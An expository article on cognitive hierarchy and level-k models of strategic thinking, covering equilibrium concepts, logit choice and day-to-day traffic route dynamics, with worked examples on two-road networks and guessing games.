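# Cognitive hierarchy models of repeated choice: how predicting others a few steps ahead changes equilibrium

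## Repeated choice, best responses and equilibrium

Cognitive hierarchy models of repeated choice are mathematical models of people who repeatedly face the same decision, with results that depend on what everyone else picks. In these models, people think only a few steps ahead about what the others will do. The economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed cognitive hierarchy theory in 2004, and most applications since have been to games that people play once. Transport researchers have also applied it to daily route choice, and most of the examples here come from that work.

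Suppose a commuter can take either of two roads to work, and the river road was faster yesterday. If she expects the same traffic today, she takes the river road. A second commuter sees the same traffic report but expects many others to crowd onto the river road, so he takes the other one. In *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a traffic model based on the second commuter's reasoning, after an online experiment in which participants sometimes chose yesterday's second-shortest route instead of the shortest.

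The second commuter is right only if most people reason like the first. If the whole town avoids the river road, it stays empty and the drivers who avoided it cause a jam elsewhere. In the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) make the same point about drivers who avoid the freeway, since other drivers are surely second-guessing in the same way. The next question is whether this guessing ever settles, and if so, where.

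### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game is any situation in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. The result is called a payoff if more of it is better (money, satisfaction) and a cost if less of it is better (travel time, tolls). A best response is the choice with the highest payoff, or the lowest cost, given what a person expects the others to do, so it can still be a bad choice if those expectations are wrong.

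In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) considered games in which each player has a finite list of strategies and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which each player's choice is a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody can gain by switching alone. Players may also randomise over several strategies. In a longer paper a year later, Nash showed that a combination of randomised strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every strategy a player uses with positive probability is a best response. The same condition is applied to roads below.

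The definition does not explain how people find an equilibrium, and there may be more than one. Boyles and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who have just broken up and live in a town with two bars. Each is happy if they go to different bars and miserable if they meet. Alice at the first bar and Bob at the second is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In another game, two pensioners, Ginger and Harold, each show one side of a penny. Ginger wins both coins if the sides match, and Harold wins them if they differ. If Ginger always shows heads, Harold learns to show tails, so Ginger switches to tails, and so on without end. The only equilibrium is for each to choose at random, showing heads half the time, and they will not reach it if they keep best-responding to each other's last move.

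### Two pairs of roads

With thousands of drivers, one driver switching roads barely changes anyone's travel time, so modellers treat traffic as a continuous fluid and consider only what share of it takes each road. Nash equilibrium then becomes user equilibrium, a principle that goes back to John Wardrop in 1952. In user equilibrium, every road in use has the same travel time, and no unused road is faster.

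Boyles and colleagues derive the principle from two assumptions: each driver wants the quickest route, and each driver knows the travel times. They defend the second assumption for commuting, which is habitual, but concede that it would be a poor one for tourists in a national park. Under these assumptions, if two roads in use have different travel times, some drivers switch to the faster one. Three equilibria are possible: everyone takes road 1 and it is no slower than road 2, everyone takes road 2 and it is no slower than road 1, or both roads are used and their travel times are equal.

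The running examples are two small networks that can be solved by hand. In both, total demand is 1, a share x of drivers takes road 1, and the remaining 1 − x takes road 2.

When a share x of drivers takes the first of the two identical roads, that road costs 4x and the other costs 4(1 − x). Each road costs nothing when empty and 4 when everybody is on it. The two costs are equal at x = 1/2, where every driver has a cost of 2.

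When a share x of drivers takes road 1, the unequal roads cost 1 + 2x and 2(1 − x). Congestion raises the cost at the same rate on both, but road 1 has an added fixed cost of 1, as a longer road would. Setting 1 + 2x = 2(1 − x) gives 4x = 1, so a quarter of the drivers take road 1 and every driver's cost is 1.5. Having everyone on one road is not an equilibrium, because drivers would switch to the empty one. With everyone on road 2, that road costs 2 and road 1 costs 1. With everyone on road 1, that road costs 3 and road 2 costs 0.

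### Noisy choice and logit equilibrium

User equilibrium requires drivers to notice any saving, however small. Boyles and colleagues ask whether anyone can really tell a route of 16 minutes from one of 15 minutes and 59 seconds. The usual remedy is the logit response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option i, whose cost is cᵢ, is

P(i) = exp(−θcᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θcⱼ)

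where the sum runs over all the options. For two roads this reduces to

P(road 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(c₁ − c₂))).

The parameter θ is the sensitivity, and a larger θ means fewer mistakes. Suppose road 1 is one unit worse than road 2. Half the drivers take road 1 at θ = 0, about 27% at θ = 1, and about 5% at θ = 3. As θ grows without limit, the logit response approaches the best response. Some papers, such as *Stability and bifurcations in transportation networks with heterogeneous users* (Cianfanelli, Como and Toso, 2022), use the noise level 1/θ instead.

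The logit formula can be derived by assuming that each person sees the cost of every option plus a random error, and picks whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula gives the probability that each option is chosen. The errors can be misperceptions or private reasons that the modeller does not observe, such as a liking for the scenery; the mathematics is the same. Independence is a strong assumption on a real network, where two routes may share most of their length, but it is easier to accept for two separate roads. The rule is still in regular use. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) combines it with a running average of past travel costs to describe how commuters adjust.

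The logit formula converts costs into shares, but on a congested road the costs also depend on the shares. A logit equilibrium is a set of shares that stays the same when people respond noisily to the costs those shares produce. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the general idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, and the logit version is the best known. Their players respond to expected payoffs with some error and assume that everyone else does too. Transport researchers call the corresponding state stochastic user equilibrium.

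On the unequal roads the cost difference is (1 + 2x) − 2(1 − x) = 4x − 1, so with θ = 1 the logit equilibrium solves

x = 1 / (1 + exp(4x − 1)).

The equation can't be solved for x algebraically, but trial and error works quickly. The right-hand side falls as x rises, so there is exactly one solution, about 0.376. The travel cost is then 1.75 on road 1 and 1.25 on road 2. About three in eight drivers use road 1 even though it costs more, whereas at user equilibrium one in four would use it and the two roads would cost the same. Noise has pulled the shares towards an even split. The identical roads are already evenly split without noise, so their logit equilibrium is 50% at any θ.

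| | Cost of road 1 | Cost of road 2 | User equilibrium (share on road 1) | Logit equilibrium at θ = 1 (share on road 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical roads | 4x | 4(1 − x) | 50% | 50% |
| Unequal roads | 1 + 2x | 2(1 − x) | 25% | 37.6% |

Raising θ moves the split between the unequal roads back towards user equilibrium, with road 1's share at 29.4% when θ = 5 and 27.4% when θ = 10. In general, stochastic user equilibrium approaches user equilibrium as perception errors shrink to zero. *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Caroline Fisk's 1980 work, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria.

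People in a logit equilibrium make mistakes when they choose, but their beliefs about everyone else's behaviour are correct. Cognitive hierarchy models drop this assumption of correct beliefs.

### From one round to the next

An equilibrium is a consistent state, but people who start elsewhere may never reach it. To study whether they do, a modeller uses an update rule, a function F that turns this round's share into the next round's, so that xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ). A fixed point is a share that the rule does not change, so F(x) = x. On a graph, it is where the curve of F crosses the 45-degree line.

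Boyles and colleagues give an example with buses. When x thousand people ride, the trip takes 10 + x minutes, because boarding is slower. When the trip takes t minutes, 20 − t thousand people want to ride. So when x thousand people ride, F(x) = 10 − x thousand want to ride. The fixed point is 5 thousand riders, with a trip of 15 minutes. But if F determines each day's ridership from the previous day's, starting at 4 thousand leads to 6 thousand the next day, then 4 thousand again, and ridership keeps alternating. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a closed interval to itself has at least one fixed point, but it doesn't provide a way to find that point or guarantee that applying the function repeatedly will lead there.

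Drivers who choose whichever road had the lower cost yesterday do worse than the bus passengers. If 60% of them start on road 1 of the identical pair, the costs are 2.4 and 1.6, so the next day everyone takes road 2. Road 1 then has a cost of 0 and road 2 a cost of 4, so the day after that everyone takes road 1, which now has a cost of 4. From then on, all the drivers switch roads every day and each incurs a cost of 4, twice the cost at user equilibrium. On the unequal roads, the same behaviour leads to costs of 2 and 3 on alternate days, compared with a steady 1.5 at equilibrium. Each driver knows yesterday's traffic and chooses the best response to it, but because they all choose the same road, yesterday's traffic is a terrible forecast of today's.

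Shen and colleagues point out that real traffic rarely swings like this, and that researchers have usually attributed the difference to inertia, people's reluctance to change routes. Inertia makes the swing much narrower but doesn't end it. Suppose that on the identical roads the share moves only a quarter of the way towards yesterday's cheaper road each day. The 60% becomes 45%, then about 59%, then 44%, and in the long run the share alternates between 57% and 43%. The swing persists because the same fraction of drivers on the costlier road switch each day, however small the gap in cost.

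A logit response softens that reaction, since few people switch when one option is only slightly better. It softens it enough if the fixed point is stable, meaning that behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance. For a rule in one variable, stability depends on the slope s of F at the fixed point. A small displacement d becomes roughly s·d after one round, s²·d after two, and sⁿ·d after n, so it shrinks away if s is between −1 and 1 and grows if s is below −1 or above 1. If s is negative, each round overshoots to the other side. If s is exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone does not determine stability. The bus line, with a slope of −1, neither approaches its fixed point nor moves further from it.

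If drivers give a logit response to yesterday's costs, the update rule on the unequal roads is F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(4x − 1))), and its slope at the logit equilibrium x\* is −4θx\*(1 − x\*). At θ = 1 the slope is −0.94, so the equilibrium is only just stable. Shares alternate above and below 37.6%, and a small displacement takes about eleven rounds to halve. The equilibrium becomes unstable at a θ slightly above 1.07.

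The identical roads are more sensitive, because moving a given number of drivers changes the cost difference by twice as much. The slope at x = 1/2 is −2θ, so the even split is stable only if θ is below 1/2. At θ = 1 the slope is −2, and every small displacement doubles each round. A start at 50.1% leads to roughly 49.8%, then 50.4%, and eventually to alternation between about 2% and 98%, which is nearly as extreme as the swings of drivers who make no mistakes. The logit equilibrium is still 50%, but drivers who respond to yesterday's split will not stay near it.

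This does not contradict the known result, recalled by Cianfanelli and colleagues, that logit behaviour converges to a single fixed point at every noise level when all drivers have the same cost functions. That result is for continuous time, in which a few drivers revise their choice at each instant and costs adjust as they go, so the crowd cannot overshoot. Commuters can overshoot when they all choose at once using yesterday's figures. Shen and colleagues work in discrete rounds partly for this reason, noting that continuous and discrete models of the same traffic can lead to opposite conclusions.

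Even in continuous time, traffic can fail to converge to a single point when drivers differ. Cianfanelli and colleagues simulate three populations with different cost functions that share four routes. With plenty of noise, traffic settles in the same state wherever it starts. When the noise level falls below about 0.31 (a θ above roughly 3.2), that state becomes unstable and two stable ones appear, and the starting point determines which of them traffic reaches. Cianfanelli and colleagues use "fixed point" for a resting state of the update process and "user equilibrium" for the property of the game. The distinction is useful because a process can come to rest at shares that are not a user equilibrium, such as the 37.6% on the unequal roads.

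Three populations on four routes also need more than one number to describe them, as do two kinds of driver on two roads. The Jacobian matrix then replaces the single slope. It is a table of slopes showing how each share in the next round responds to each share in this one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the rule stretches or shrinks small displacements in particular directions. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value (or modulus, for complex eigenvalues) below 1. A single eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1 makes it unstable, however quickly displacements shrink in all the other directions.

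## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy in games played once

People playing a game for the first time have no earlier rounds to learn from, so they can only predict what others will do by imagining how they will think. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe how many steps of this reasoning people take. The classic test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

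Real players stop well short of that. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this version in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). In the first round nobody chose 0, and the average guess was 36.7. Nearly half of the guesses clustered around 33 (two thirds of 50) or 22 (two thirds of 33), and at most a tenth reflected more steps of reasoning.

Nagel concluded that people start from 50, the average of a random guess, and take a step or two from there. A rival explanation is that they start from 100 and rule out guesses one round at a time, as in the equilibrium argument. Guesses would then cluster at 67, 44 and 30, but Nagel did not find this. In another version the target was four thirds of the average, so players could not rule out any guess. Most people guessed above 50, and their guesses clustered around 67 and 89, which are one and two steps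 from 50.

### Responding to one level

A level-k model turns this pattern into a rule. Level 0 is a non-strategic starting point, usually a uniformly random choice. A level k player chooses the best response to everyone else being at level k − 1, so level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. If the group is large enough that one guess barely moves the average, a level k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

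Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the idea at about the same time, using two-player games with three options for each player. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, proposed five types of player who differ in what they believe about the other players. The number of people at each level depended on which types the analysis allowed. According to Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Stahl and Wilson classified 18 of the 40 participants in their first experiment, published in 1994, as level 2 and 8 as level 1. In their 1995 analysis of a similar experiment, they added a "worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of level 1 and equilibrium players, and classified 17 people as worldly and only one as level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, because its behaviour depends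 on quantities that Stahl and Wilson estimated from the same data.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published a sharper test in 2006. They had 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games without seeing any results between games. Each player had their own range and target, and earned more the closer their guess came to their target times the other player's guess. Suppose Ann may guess from 300 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and Ben may guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 1.5. A level 1 Ann assumes Ben guesses at random, which averages 500, so she guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level 2 Ann assumes Ben is at level 1 and multiplies the middle of her range by his target, 1.5 × 400 = 600, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. Her equilibrium guess is 500, which takes 22 rounds of elimination to reach.

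Each rule produces its own series of 16 numbers, so a close match is unlikely to be luck. Crawford and colleagues report that 43 of the 88 participants matched one rule almost exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3 and 8 matched equilibrium. The other 45 fit the rules less clearly, and after further checks Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 unclassified.

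### Responding to all the lower levels

A level 2 player in a level-k model is sure that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange belief to hold in a mixed population. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, had each player respond to all the lower levels together. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level k player believes that share to be

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) for h below k,

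and zero for level k and above. Players therefore know the relative proportions of the levels below them, but each believes that nobody else thinks as far. Camerer and colleagues defend this with psychological evidence that people overrate their own skill relative to others'. It also keeps the model easy to solve. Level 1 depends only on level 0, level 2 only on levels 0 and 1, and so on, so there is no fixed point to find.

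For the shares themselves they use the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. The ratio of level k players to level k − 1 players is then τ/k, which falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues chose this shape because each extra step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer and fewer people should take it. In four of the five data sets they checked, it fitted almost as well as a model that estimated the share of each level separately.

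With τ = 1.5, there are three level 1 players for every two level 0 players. A level 2 player in the guessing game therefore believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. The table continues the calculation, with the same shares for both models.

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
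|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Whole population | 100% | 30.3 | 33.5 |

As the level rises, cognitive hierarchy guesses approach about 22.3, the winning number, which is two thirds of the true average of 33.5. Level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, so a level-k player who thinks too many steps ahead guesses below the winning number. Few people reach the levels where the two models differ most, so the population averages are only about three points apart.

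Vincent Crawford prefers level-k because it requires players to know less. In *Strategic Thinking* (2024), a set of lecture slides, he points out that a level-k player needs to know only the game. From level 2 up, a cognitive hierarchy player must also know how the population divides between the levels, and Crawford notes that most participants "are not econometricians". The 2006 experiment, in which participants had to look up the ranges and targets, gives his view some support. Crawford and colleagues report that participants mostly made the limited searches that level-k reasoning needs, whereas a cognitive hierarchy player would have looked up more.

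### An average of about 1.5 steps

Camerer and colleagues first fitted τ to 24 sets of results from guessing games, choosing the value that best reproduced the average guess in each. The fitted values have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Because they chose τ to match the average guess, a close match to that average is not evidence for the model. The spread of the guesses is a fairer check, and the predicted and actual standard deviations correlated at 0.72.

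They then turned to 33 small matrix games from earlier experiments, 22 games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise, and a market entry game. Participants played these games without feedback. For these games, they estimated τ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The median estimate was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for games not yet tested.

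That figure describes a population. With τ = 1.5, about a fifth of players take no steps and another fifth take three or more. τ also varies a good deal with the people and the game. In the guessing games, the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a three-person version, it was 1.8 for students at Caltech and 0.1 for students at a nearby community college. The estimate fell almost to zero when the target was more than the average, which seems to confuse people at first, and it roughly doubled in another version when the stakes rose from $1 to $4. A person's level may not carry over from one game to another. Crawford and colleagues describe an experiment by Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski in which participants' levels in Nagel's game were only weakly related to their levels in hide-and-seek.

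A low level doesn't prove that a player has limited ability. In Nagel's groups the winning number was about 25, close to a level 2 guess, and anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Crawford and colleagues think people stop early mainly because they expect others to, though they concede that the evidence is inconclusive.

The least reliable part of the estimate is the share of level 0 players, which τ = 1.5 fixes at 22%. Crawford objects that this share is usually at or near zero in models that estimate it freely. In the cognitive hierarchy model, only level 0 players choose at random, so level 0 has to account for every choice that fits no higher level, including mistakes by people who thought carefully. At τ = 1.5, players above level 0 average 1.9 steps.

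No value of τ fits three of Stahl and Wilson's games well, because many participants chose the equilibrium option and no number of steps leads to it. The best fit for these games is a τ of 0, which treats everyone as choosing at random. Camerer and colleagues left them out when they estimated a single τ for that data set.

### Why some games look close to equilibrium at once

First-round choices in the guessing game are far from equilibrium, but in some other games inexperienced players come close to it immediately. The best-known case is market entry. Many people simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction d of them. Entrants earn 1 if at most that fraction enter and 0 otherwise, while those who stay out earn 0.5. In equilibrium the fraction who enter is close to d. In experiments it rises steadily with d even though the players cannot communicate, which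 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said looked "like magic".

Camerer and colleagues explain it by differences in how many steps ahead people think. Suppose the market has room for 30% and τ = 1.5. Half of the level 0 players enter. Level 1 players expect 50% entry, so they stay out. Level 2 players believe that 40% of the others are at level 0, so they expect only 20% entry and go in. Level 3 players also take the level 2 entrants into account, expect about 45% entry, and stay out, as does everyone above them. In total, 36% enter. The same calculation gives 11% entry when there is room for 10%, 64% when there is room for 70%, and 89% when there is room for 90%. Players at each level correct for the crowding or the gap left by lower levels, almost as if they moved after them. Entry is still slightly too high in small markets and slightly too low in large ones, as it is in experiments. In the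 model, these errors arise because level 0 players enter half the time whatever the demand.

Level-k does much worse here. When there is room for fewer than half the players, level 1 players stay out, level 2 players expect an empty market and enter, level 3 players expect a full one and stay out, and higher levels continue to alternate. With the same shares as before, 41% would enter whether there was room for 10% or 40%. But the cognitive hierarchy model fits less neatly than the explanation suggests. In Camerer and colleagues' own entry experiment, with groups of 12, the estimated τ was 0.73, which puts nearly half the players at level 0.

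Route choice has the same structure. On the unequal roads of the previous section, road 1 is the better choice when fewer than 25% of drivers use it, so it works like a market with room for 25%. With τ = 1.5, level 2 drivers take road 1 and the other drivers above level 0 avoid it, which gives it a 36% share. The logit equilibrium at θ = 1 gives a similar share, 37.6%, but its excess over 25% comes from noisy choices. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the excess arises even though every driver above level 0 chooses the best road given a wrong belief about the others.

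Entry and route choice reward people for doing the opposite of the crowd, so the higher levels offset the lower ones. In games that reward matching, the higher levels repeat the lower levels' errors instead. Camerer and colleagues illustrate this with a pricing experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30 and the equilibrium prices were 11 and 14. When players gained by pricing high while others priced low, they chose prices close to equilibrium. When they gained by matching each other, the median price was 22 or 23. With τ = 1.5 the model gives the right median in three of the four samples, but only if we also assume that players ignore inflation when they compare payoffs and that level 1 players expect the others' random prices to move together.

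Play can also be close to equilibrium for only one of the players. In a matrix game that Camerer and colleagues use as a typical case, one option is best for the first player whatever the second does, and 92% of first players chose it. A second player who anticipates this can easily see the best reply. But a level 1 player assumes the first player chooses at random, which gives the other option a higher expected payoff. About 36% of second players chose that option, compared with 0% predicted by equilibrium and 45% by the cognitive hierarchy model.

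### The dispute over level 0

The main objection to both models is that their predictions can change with the assumption about level 0, which Camerer and colleagues themselves call a placeholder. How much the assumption matters depends on the game. In the guessing game, if level 0 players average a instead of 50, a level 2 player in the level-k model guesses 4a/9. That guess lies between 0 and 44 for any a, and the range shrinks by a third with each further level. On the unequal roads, the effect of the assumption does not shrink at higher levels. If level 0 drivers split evenly, level 1 drivers take road 2 and level 2 drivers take road 1. If only 20% of level 0 drivers take road 1, every higher level in the level-k model takes the opposite road from the one it takes after an even split.

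Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, work out what level-k can predict when the starting point, which they call the anchor, is free to vary. They study people who overlook the connection between what others do and what others know. In one of their examples, a project is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 knows which, and takes part only if it is good. Player 2 doesn't know, and must decide whether to enter. Staying out pays 0, and entering pays 1 if player 1 takes part. If player 1 stays away, entering loses 1 when the project is good and 5 when it is bad, an average loss of 2.

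Suppose player 2 is at level 1 and believes that player 1 takes part with probability q, regardless of the project. Entering is then worth q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2. If level 0 is uniformly random, q is 1/2 and player 2 stays out, but player 2 enters for any q above 2/3. At level 2, player 2 realises that player 1 stays away only from bad projects. Entering is then worth 3/4 − 5/4 = −1/2, so player 2 stays out whatever level 0 is assumed to do.

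Cohen and Li prove a general version of this limit. Whatever the anchor, a level k choice survives k rounds of deleting options that are not a best response to any belief about which remaining options other players will choose. The anchor can therefore lead to the widest range of choices at level 1, where a large share of real players seem to be. In a game like road choice, each road is the best response to some belief, so nothing is ever deleted.

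Defenders of level-k reply that level 0 is not arbitrary. Crawford and colleagues interpret it as a player's first guess about the others, made before thinking about their incentives, so it need not describe any real player. They argue that in an unfamiliar game with neutral labels, the natural first guess is that every choice is equally likely. The 2006 experiment supports this, because Costa-Gomes and Crawford calculated the guesses for levels 1, 2 and 3 from a uniformly random level 0, and 35 participants matched them closely. Burchardi and Penczynski tested the assumption more directly by having pairs of teammates discuss Nagel's game in writing. More than half the participants reasoned from some kind of level 0, and most of those started from random choice.

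When a game includes labels or messages that could guide people's first instincts, defenders of level-k models adapt level 0 to the game. For hide-and-seek, they assume that level 0 favours the places that stand out. Crawford's example for messages comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming waits in ambush on one of two escape roads and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and rides into the ambush. If level 0 were random, the fires would carry no information. Crawford instead assumes that level 0 senders tell the truth and level 0 receivers believe them, which makes Cao Cao level 2 and Kongming level 3.

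These choices are sensible, but each kind of game needs a new one, and a prediction tests the model only if the modeller chooses before seeing the data. Repeated play narrows the choice, because the previous round gives everyone a visible starting point. For the later rounds of the guessing game, Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

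## Predicting the next round from the last one

Models of repeated choice replace the random level 0 with the last round's observed play. A commuter on her second day can look at yesterday's traffic and work out how people will react to it, instead of imagining what an unthinking crowd would do.

*Cognitive Hierarchy*, a follow-up to Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 paper, describes their original model as a way to predict one-shot games and "initial conditions in repeated games". The model could predict traffic on the first day but not on later days, which Shen and colleagues built their framework to predict.

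### From yesterday's traffic to today's choice

At the start of each day, drivers know what share of all traffic took each road the day before, perhaps from a traffic information service. They don't know which kinds of thinker made up the traffic on each road.

A 0-step player expects today's split to match yesterday's and responds to it. A 1-step player believes all the others are 0-step players, so she predicts how they will respond to yesterday's traffic and responds to the resulting split. A 2-step player believes the others are a mixture of 0-step and 1-step players, so he predicts what each group will do and responds to the combined split. Higher steps continue in the same way, but Shen and colleagues stop at 2.

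A 0-step player here reacts to past travel costs without predicting anything, rather than picking a road at random. A population made up only of 0-step players therefore behaves like a conventional traffic model. Shen and colleagues see this as an advantage because the older models become special cases of theirs.

Prediction also requires more knowledge. A 0-step player needs only yesterday's travel times, but a 1-step player must also know how quickly each road slows down as traffic builds, because she is estimating travel times for a split that has not happened yet.

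### The update rule

For two roads, let x be the share of all drivers who took road 1 yesterday, and let zₖ be the share of k-step players who did. Today's share of k-step players on road 1 is

zₖ′ = αTₖ + (1 − α)zₖ

where Tₖ is the group's target, the share that would take road 1 if the whole group acted on its prediction. The adjustment rate α is the fraction of the way that the group moves towards the target. At α = 1 it goes straight there, and a low α means strong inertia. The new total is the average over the groups, weighted by their shares of the population:

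x′ = p₀z₀′ + p₁z₁′ + p₂z₂′.

The target depends on how people respond to predicted costs. In the logit version it is Tₖ = R(πₖ, θ). Here πₖ is the share of traffic that k-step players expect on road 1, and R(π, θ) is the share that the logit formula gives road 1 at sensitivity θ, with both costs calculated at the expected share π. The expectations are

π₀ = x

π₁ = α̂R(π₀, θ̂) + (1 − α̂)x

π₂ = α̂[q₀R(π₀, θ̂) + q₁R(π₁, θ̂)] + (1 − α̂)x

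with q₀ = p₀/(p₀ + p₁) and q₁ = p₁/(p₀ + p₁).

The parameters with hats represent what players at step 1 and above believe about others. θ is people's actual sensitivity to a difference in cost, and θ̂ is the sensitivity that higher-step players attribute to lower-step players. Higher-step players over-predict how many people will switch if θ̂ is larger than θ, and under-predict if it is smaller. Similarly, α̂ is the adjustment rate that they attribute to others. Shen and colleagues assume that all the higher steps share the same θ̂ and α̂, partly to keep the number of parameters down.

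The step shares p₀, p₁ and p₂ set each group's weight in the total and determine what 2-step players believe. Those players know the ratio of 0-step to 1-step players, and the shares they assign to these two groups, q₀ and q₁, always add up to 1, however many 2-step players there are.

Inertia also causes prediction errors. Players predict from the overall split x, which is all they observe, but each group starts from its own split zₖ. If α is below 1 and the groups split differently across the roads yesterday, a 1-step player can know θ and α exactly and still mispredict what 0-step players will do.

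The framework can also use other rules for the target and cover networks with many routes and destinations. Shen and colleagues analyse a second version, in which people move from their current roads to ones with lower predicted cost, with a sensitivity γ in place of θ. Unlike the logit target, this target depends on where people already are.

Many earlier models give commuters a longer memory, usually a running average of past travel costs. Shen and colleagues leave this out because, they report, it barely improved the fit to their experimental data, and because they wanted to separate the effects of prediction and memory. Inertia still gives the model a simple kind of memory, since people who don't adjust repeat an older choice.

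### One round on the unequal roads

On the unequal roads, the travel cost is 1 + 2x on road 1 and 2(1 − x) on road 2, so the difference is 4x − 1. Suppose traffic split evenly yesterday, and half the drivers are 0-step players while the other half are 1-step players. Let θ = θ̂ = 1 and α = α̂ = 1, so the 1-step players predict the 0-step players exactly and nobody has inertia.

Yesterday road 1 cost 2 and road 2 cost 1. The 0-step players expect the same costs today, and 1/(1 + e) = 26.9% of them take road 1. The 1-step players predict this split, but they assume that everyone chooses as the 0-step players do. They therefore expect 26.9% of all traffic to take road 1, which would make the roads cost 1.54 and 1.46. This difference is so small that 48.1% of the 1-step players take road 1.

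The overall share on road 1 is therefore halfway between the two, at 37.5%. A 2-step player would have predicted this share, because he believes that half of the others are 0-step and half are 1-step, which is true in this population. He would expect road 1 to cost 0.5 more than road 2, and would take road 1 with probability 37.8%.

| | Share expected on road 1 | Expected extra cost of road 1 | Share who choose road 1 |
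|---|---|---|---|
| 0-step | 50% | 1.00 | 26.9% |
| 1-step | 26.9% | 0.08 | 48.1% |
| 2-step | 37.5% | 0.50 | 37.8% |

Players who think further ahead do worse in this round. Road 1 has a cost of 1.75 and road 2 a cost of 1.25, so the average cost is 1.38 for 0-step players and 1.49 for 1-step players. The 1-step players stayed off road 2 to avoid a crowd, but only half of that crowd appeared because the other half were also 1-step players.

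Their mistake does help the traffic as a whole to settle. A population of 0-step players would go from 50% to 26.9% today and 48.1% tomorrow, and would keep swinging for many rounds. With these parameters, 1-step players choose today what a crowd of 0-step players would choose tomorrow. The two groups land on opposite sides of the logit equilibrium (37.6%), and the total lands almost exactly on it. As a formula, the update rule for this population is

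F(x) = ½R(x, 1) + ½R(R(x, 1), 1).

Other parameter values give less tidy results. If the 1-step players over-predict, with θ̂ = 3, they expect only 4.7% of traffic on road 1, and 69.2% of them take it. If they under-predict, with θ̂ = 0.5, they expect 37.8% of traffic there, and only 37.5% of them take it. The 0-step players don't predict anyone's reactions, so they choose the same way in both cases.

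If θ̂ is set back to 1 and everyone adjusts only halfway (α = α̂ = 0.5), the 0-step players move from 50% to 38.4%. The 1-step players expect all the traffic to do the same, which would leave road 1 clearly worse. They therefore move halfway towards a target of 36.9%, reaching 43.4%. Inertia makes the two groups more alike, partly because 1-step players see less reason to avoid a road that fills slowly.

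### How different authors number the steps

Authors number the steps differently. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) studies populations that play the same game repeatedly. It uses level 0 for inertia and level 1 for a player who expects everyone else to repeat their current choices, which is a 0-step player in this report. Rosemarie Nagel's count for the later rounds of the guessing game is also one higher than this report's, because she counts a guess of two thirds of the previous average as one step.

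| What the player expects | Shen and colleagues | Nax and Newton | Nagel, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no prediction and sticks with the last round | no separate type | level 0 | 0 steps |
| Everyone repeats the last round | 0-step | level 1 | 1 step |
| Everyone responds to the last round | 1-step | level 2 | 2 steps |
| A mixture of 0-step and 1-step players | 2-step | no counterpart | no counterpart |

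The last row has gaps because Nax and Newton's main model is a level-k model, so no player in it expects a mixture of levels. Its players respond noisily but expect others to respond without noise, which is the extreme case of over-prediction, with θ̂ infinitely large in the notation above. On the unequal roads, after an even split, a level 2 player would expect nobody on road 1 and, at θ = 1, would take it with probability 73%.

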